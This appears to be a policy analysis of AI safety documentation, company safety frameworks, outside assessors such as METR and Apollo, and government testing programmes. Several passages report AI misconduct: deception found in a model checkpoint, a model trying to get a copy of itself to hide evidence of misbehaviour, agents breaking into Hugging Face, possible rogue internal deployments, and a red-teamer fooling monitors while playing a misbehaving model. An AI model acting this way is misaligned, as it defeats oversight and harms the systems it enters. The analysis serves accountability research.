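Small organisations can document a model well. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public bodies, scored 39 models from 13 organisations on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. The highest went to Apertus 70B, an open model that the research project Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind. It scored seven points more than the best models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

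Most models on public platforms come with much less. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched 4.2 million Hugging Face repository cards, which each describe a model, dataset or application. Only 1,394, or 0.033%, mentioned the EU AI Act in a relevant way. The search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission's enforcement powers began. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 94% contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that they complied without explaining how, and others passed the responsibility on to users.

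This is weak evidence about harm assessment, because most of these repositories are probably outside the Act's safety rules, the study counted only English text, and a developer can meet a requirement without naming the law. The researchers note that not mentioning the Act does not by itself imply a lack of compliance. A third of the model repositories had no card, which is more telling, because a person who downloads one of those models finds no description of any tests there.

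When developers do publish model cards, the cards tend to cover safety least thoroughly. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model, which makes it hard to compare them automatically. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements. Six of the ten discussed the risks of using the model, but only one explained what the developer had done to prevent harm. Earlier researchers had singled out five of the ten for praise, so typical cards may well be worse.

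User complaints don't fill the gap. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on the platform that alleged a breach of the Act. One user started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

### Late and missing system cards

Large companies have also released models without the documents they had promised. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer had those thresholds.

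xAI published no explanation for removing them, so outsiders can't tell whether it decided they were badly chosen or found it convenient to drop them.

xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in breach of the new framework, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from company documents. That was within weeks of publishing it.

The problem extends beyond xAI. In spring 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. That reason may have been sound, but it shows that a developer can avoid publishing a safety document by choosing how to classify its model.

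Publishing a model card late does more harm than leaving a paragraph out of an old one. If outsiders learn about a test three weeks after release, they have had no chance to question it beforehand, and customers may already have built products on the model.

### Who decides on release

Companies describe their release procedures better than most other parts of their governance. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead. The frameworks are much weaker on whether anyone outside the normal chain of command can object and be heard. The table combines Stelling and colleagues' findings on the 2025 frameworks with the Future of Life Institute's findings on later versions.

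| Developer | Who decides | Protection for dissent in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer"; the board and a separate trust receive the reports | Anonymous reporting, a promised policy against retaliation, no contracts that stop staff raising safety concerns |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse them | A whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation |
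| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", without further detail | Little or nothing |
| Meta | A leadership team; the board has no stated power over release | Little or nothing |
| xAI | No defined decision-maker | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government agencies |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice or decide without the group. A committee of the board can then ask for information, and the board can overturn the decision, but it can stop a release only if it learns of the problem in time.

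The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. One argument for leaving the final decision with executives is that they answer for the company and can weigh risks the group doesn't study. A smaller change would let them keep that power but require OpenAI to publish each override and the reasons for it.

A company's written protections for dissent are weak evidence of how it treats people who use them. xAI scored 75% for the protections in its 2025 framework, but the institute's experts gave it an F for governance in 2026. The best governance grade was Anthropic's B. The experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

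Microsoft's framework scored highest on internal audit, at 50%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. Without an internal auditor, the staff who prepared the evidence for a release may be the only people who check it.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Testers told the newspaper that the change was due to competition.

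OpenAI's testing has since become broader. By mid-2026 it led the AI Safety Index on risk assessment because of its wide range of evaluations and its work with several outside testers. But this breadth doesn't show that each tester had enough time. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use. The other eight developers didn't disclose how their outside tests related to internal use, so they may do the same or worse.

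The timing commitments that Stelling and colleagues describe cover how often a company tests, but don't guarantee testers a minimum number of days. Naver promised to test every three months, or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months, to account for improvements made after training. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less even on frequency.

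Outsiders could easily check a fixed minimum testing period if the company published the date testers received a nearly final model. The rule would need an exception for trivial updates, and the period would have to restart after a significant change.

### Whether a failed test binds the company

Developers made few firm commitments in their 2025 frameworks about what they would do after a bad test result. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that already existed elsewhere might not count. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down. Eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on this point.

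In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced it with a commitment to consider a pause under certain conditions, which depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

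The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel were unconvinced, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges, and that some now allow for adjustments when competitors take fewer precautions. If each company may lower its standards to match its least careful rival, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

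Anthropic's argument is strongest when a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, because holding back a second one then prevents little harm. It is much weaker for the company in the lead, because withholding its model prevents harm until a rival has a comparable one. The argument also applies better to training than to release, since a company can keep researching a model without selling it to the public.

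Anthropic did something similar two months later when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. So a company can hold a model back without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it doing so the next time, when the commercial cost may be higher.

The leading developers have also said they would support slowing or pausing together. According to the institute, they would do so only if many companies in several countries stopped at the same time under rules everyone could verify, and they haven't defined what would start or end such a pause. For now, if a test at any of these companies has a bad result, the company's leaders decide what to do, with fewer consequences fixed in advance than in 2025.

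### Changes that companies don't announce

Anthropic explained its change of policy at length, but many other changes to safety frameworks get no such explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the scope of a test or the strength of an obligation, then checked whether a reader of the company's announcement or changelog would have learned of it.

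xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight, Zhu found 392 material changes:

- The company's account clearly identified 36% of them.
- It mentioned the general subject of another 34%, but not what had changed.
- It left out the remaining 30%.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies' accounts of these changes did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

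Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of what would count. The revised threshold refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but outsiders can now hardly tell when a model has reached this level.

Even Anthropic did not list all of the changes it made in version 3.0, though it explained why it had loosened its commitments. Zhu counted 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of them. For example, it never mentioned that the company had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up versions showing every edit. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

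The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and settled the disputed cases himself. The models often disagreed with his final codes on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed much more closely on whether commitments had become weaker, so his results on that question are more reliable.

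### The first year of California's law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which was the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks but was applying its most extensive cyber safeguards as a precaution, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, a watchdog group alleged that the release might have broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to a second Fortune article (2026). The case shows one benefit of the law, since the group could hold OpenAI to a published text, although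 this doesn't settle whether the safeguards were adequate.

So far, SB 53 doesn't appear to have made framework revisions easier to follow. The law requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67% in five revisions made afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no improvement. This is probably because the law requires companies to explain why a framework changed, but not to list what changed.

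Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, with a changelog that covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It has removed the three earlier versions from the site where it publishes the document, so readers can see the changes Anthropic reports but can't check them against the original texts. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would take a developer little work, since its staff must already know what they edited.

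Large developers regularly send California reports on the risks of internal use, but these are confidential, so some of the most useful information never reaches the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a company could understate those risks if no outsider can check its reports, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to do so because the written record could later expose them. The record deters companies only if someone eventually obtains independent evidence to compare with it, and SB 53 doesn't require any outside evaluation that would provide that evidence.

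Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law, SB 53, for requiring companies to disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 after cybersecurity incidents of its own, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

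## The record of outside assessors

California's law doesn't require outside evaluation, so private assessors mostly work on terms they negotiated with the developer. Those terms determine which models the assessors see, how long they have to test them, and what they can publish.

METR and Apollo Research publish lists of their work, which show how few developers they cover. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It wrote 12 in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments since August 2024, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't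 intend.

Apollo often tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ends. In May 2025 it found more strategic deception in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 than in any frontier model it had studied before. Early testing gives a developer time to act on such a finding, but the released version may behave differently.

Many of Apollo's recent conclusions are comparisons. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier OpenAI models, and it reported much the same about GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. Comparisons are easier to defend than absolute claims, but if each model is slightly riskier than the one before, every model can pass while the total increase in risk becomes large.

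An outside assessor that can't reach a conclusion has no power to delay a launch. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model that month.

### What assessors can see

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what an assessor can get from a cooperative developer. Through an interface to its servers, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning traces. It also provided a guide to its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

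The internal information was particularly useful. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An assessor with access only to the public product would probably never have learned of them.

This METR assessment was roughly level 1 on the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. METR's list of what it received doesn't include staff interviews or a chance to repeat OpenAI's tests, both of which belong to level 2.

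METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says the review didn't lead it to change any conclusions. METR could also publish any part that relied only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

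OpenAI's right to approve publication covered METR's most important finding, that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because the finding relied partly on confidential benchmark scores. OpenAI may never have considered blocking anything, but readers see only the reports a company has approved and can't tell whether it would have approved a less favorable one.

Access also creates work for the assessor. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

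An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A new assessor would need similar protection before a developer could responsibly share an unreleased model.

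### Time, computing power and staff

Several testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it.

A cap on simultaneous runs can prevent a thorough test even when the assessor has enough staff. Suppose each run of an agent task takes two hours and the cap is 20 runs at once. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 failure rate would require 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take twelve and a half days. A tester with four days could complete only 960 runs.

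Tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the assessor EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built around serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same flaws. At those prices, the information alone for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million.

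This evidence is testimony from assessors, who benefit from longer access. Some spoke to Axios anonymously, and their accounts are hard to check because developers rarely publish when testing began and ended. But the accounts agree with what testers told the Financial Times about OpenAI in 2025. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, gave Axios a plausible reason for the short testing periods. Companies provide access voluntarily, so assessors have to "stay on their good side".

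METR doesn't seem to be short of money or applicants. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit, though less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the following quarter. METR has also reported strong interest from job candidates.

METR's staff is still too small to assess every developer, even if all of them invited it in. It lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy team. In the earlier illustration, assessing 25 developers took 59 full-time assessors, and METR's 27 technical staff also do basic research, build software and investigate incidents.

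METR takes no payment for assessing companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. Taking no payment for assessments removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

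Assessors increasingly use AI to review evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' reports often left out key details or were overconfident.

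Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into outside systems during tests, and found three. The AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set before METR's researchers had read any of the material.

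### Reviewing a developer's argument

METR also reviews the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, which usually takes less time than testing a model. For its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published the review on 12 March, about five weeks after the model came out. That was too late to affect the release, but Anthropic had revised the report during the review, and METR expected the public version to reflect the revisions.

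In May, METR criticised another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI will take over AI research, for not adequately supporting its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR estimated that this was already happening at Anthropic.

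The next review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

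Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

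METR's agreement that the risk was low is a much weaker endorsement than it sounds, because it relied on the models' limited ability. Such a safety case stops holding when the models improve, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and some of them made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. An outsider with only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic.

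Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak inferences but can't easily find false or missing facts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. It deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, though a company that can veto reviews might block the next one.

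Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks the field may be trying to audit companies too early. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare accounts with an agreed standard, but METR had to work out what good evidence about misalignment would look like. Cotra would rather companies shared the evidence so that more people could argue about it.

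### Assessing whole companies

Most assessments begin because a developer is about to release a model. METR thinks this is the wrong trigger for assessing loss-of-control risks, and has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. In 2026 it tried assessing companies instead.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning traces, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed whether such agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

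METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Companies can monitor a model this way if it has to reason in writing. METR and Redwood staff later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and again found new vulnerabilities. Testing the finished model would not have revealed faults in the company's monitoring.

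The four companies could not veto the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact their own information, and any of them could leave silently before approving its release. So a fifth company could have taken part and withdrawn without readers knowing.

METR also disclosed how its relationships with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices don't show that the conclusions are wrong, but they make the report less useful for judging which company is the most careless.

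The four participants also had the four highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Companies that neglect safety have less reason to volunteer, so a voluntary exercise is likely to miss the developers that most need assessing.

In its second exercise, from August to October 2026, METR examined a single company in more depth, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI.

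The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He notes that Greenblatt, now at METR, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% this year. He argues that the change is much clearer when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. This is good evidence for company-wide assessment, since testing each model at launch would have made the change look less worrying.

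METR then compared its findings with Anthropic's own account in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

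Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted much of the evidence, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with little way to judge METR's conclusions. METR regretted that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, according to a German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

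### Periodic assessments or one per release?

METR considers periodic company-wide assessment much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. Agents can do harm inside a company before any customer sees them, as the Hugging Face incident showed. After that incident, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. Monitoring and security also protect many models at once, so there is little point in examining them again for every launch, and an assessor who isn't working towards a launch date is harder to rush.

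The argument is convincing for the risks that METR studies, but it applies much less to misuse. Whether a stranger can use a model to build a weapon depends on the released version and its safeguards. A company might pass an assessment in March and release a model with a faulty filter in April. If the model were open-weight, nobody could undo the mistake at the next assessment.

Assessments also go out of date. METR's first assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and its report came out on 19 May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, so the public had no findings from that assessment at the launch. With an assessment every six months, a model released just after one could be in use for half a year before the next.

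Giving up the assessment before release would also remove a natural point of decision. Before a launch, the company has to decide whether to release the model, and a bad result is a reason to wait. A periodic report may arrive when no decision is due, and its readers may not act on it. A company could avoid this by agreeing in advance how it will respond to a bad report, for example by restricting its internal agents until it has repaired its monitoring.

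Company-wide assessment may not save much work either. METR hasn't said how many people worked on its 11-week assessment at Anthropic. If six did, it took 66 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Doing this twice a year at five leading developers would take 660 person-weeks, or about 15 full-time staff. That is almost as many as the 16 who tested every release from those developers in the earlier illustration.

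The sensible arrangement is to do both, like Brundage and colleagues' mix of frequent checks and occasional deep reviews. The frequent checks should include short tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards before each release, on the version customers will get. Smaller developers that make little use of their own agents would mainly need the tests before release.

### Assessors inside the company

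In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside assessors employee-like access. Their companies and other major developers then signed a White House accord committing them to use independent external auditors or evaluators. The two companies kept their promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

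OpenAI announced four shorter and narrower arrangements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Transluce and Goodfire, the two new names in the table, are AI research labs.

| Assessor | Scale | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
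| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, with a second assessment of monitoring under discussion | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Narrower than METR had proposed |
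| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No length given | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. If the six people have enough time to interview staff and repeat internal tests, they could reach level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Level 3 would require them to inspect every model and decision, which they can't do because they aren't allowed to see model architecture.

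Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of that size would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. He compared it unfavourably with the examiner teams inside large banks. Krell's company sells security services, but the volume of material supports his point. In its own search for incidents, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look and had to use Claude to read them.

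Anthropic's other assessors have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will let assessors publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that evaluators should be independent. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

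OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

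The work looks useful. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether a model has attempted it during internal use, neither of which an outsider could learn from a finished product. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If the company refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

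But the programme falls well short of employee-like access, as thezvi argues. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Each assessor has a separate question, so a problem that doesn't fit within any one question may be nobody's responsibility. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic will also be difficult, because METR has very different access at the two companies.

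### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The firings came after the promise of employee-like access and before the announcement of the assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it did not publicly describe the misconduct.

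The researchers dispute this account. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

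The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't disclose without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. The researchers may equally be right that the company used a vague rule against people who had become inconvenient. Either way, employees who deal with assessors now have a reason to say less, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs and don't know exactly what the rule prohibited.

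Assessors depend on conversations with developers' staff to learn which documents to ask for. A week after the dismissals became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's terms for Apollo, announced in November, give employees less protection than METR's proposal would. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

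## The record of government testing programmes

Unlike METR and Apollo, governments can legally require access to models, block exports, and give their testers classified information about weapons and attackers. But the American and British programmes have relied mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. The European Union has stronger legal powers but has only begun to use them. China decides which chatbots may launch, but tests them mainly for banned content.

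| Programme | Developers covered | Harms tested | What it publishes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Five with agreements, plus some Chinese models | Cyber, biological, chemical | Guidance, and a few reports on Chinese models since June 2026 | None of its own |
| Executive Order 14409 framework (United States) | Volunteers with the most capable closed models | Mainly cyber | Nothing | None under the order |
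| AISI (Britain) | Volunteers, plus open-weight models | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control, safeguards | Many of its findings | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | All providers of the most capable models on the EU market | The four dangers in the Code of Practice | No known model assessments | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Filing system (China) | Public chatbots and similar services in mainland China | Mainly banned content | Lists of approved services | Can refuse approval |

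### The American testing centre

The Biden administration set up the American centre within the standards agency NIST in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

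OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI has better access than most private assessors, and its agreements show that competing companies will give unreleased models to the same government body.

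The figure of 40 is weaker evidence about pre-release assessment than it might appear, because the agreements also cover tests after release and the announcement gave no breakdown by developer, harm area or depth. Five developers is also a small share of the field, compared with the 20 companies that had promised safety frameworks. Meta, for example, is not one of the five.

The centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It did forty evaluations over roughly two years, or about 20 a year. If it had spent its whole budget on them, each would have cost about $500,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a level 1 audit. But the centre also writes standards and does research, so a typical evaluation must have cost less. With this budget it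 could not test 110 releases a year in any depth.

### Four days, then three months

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

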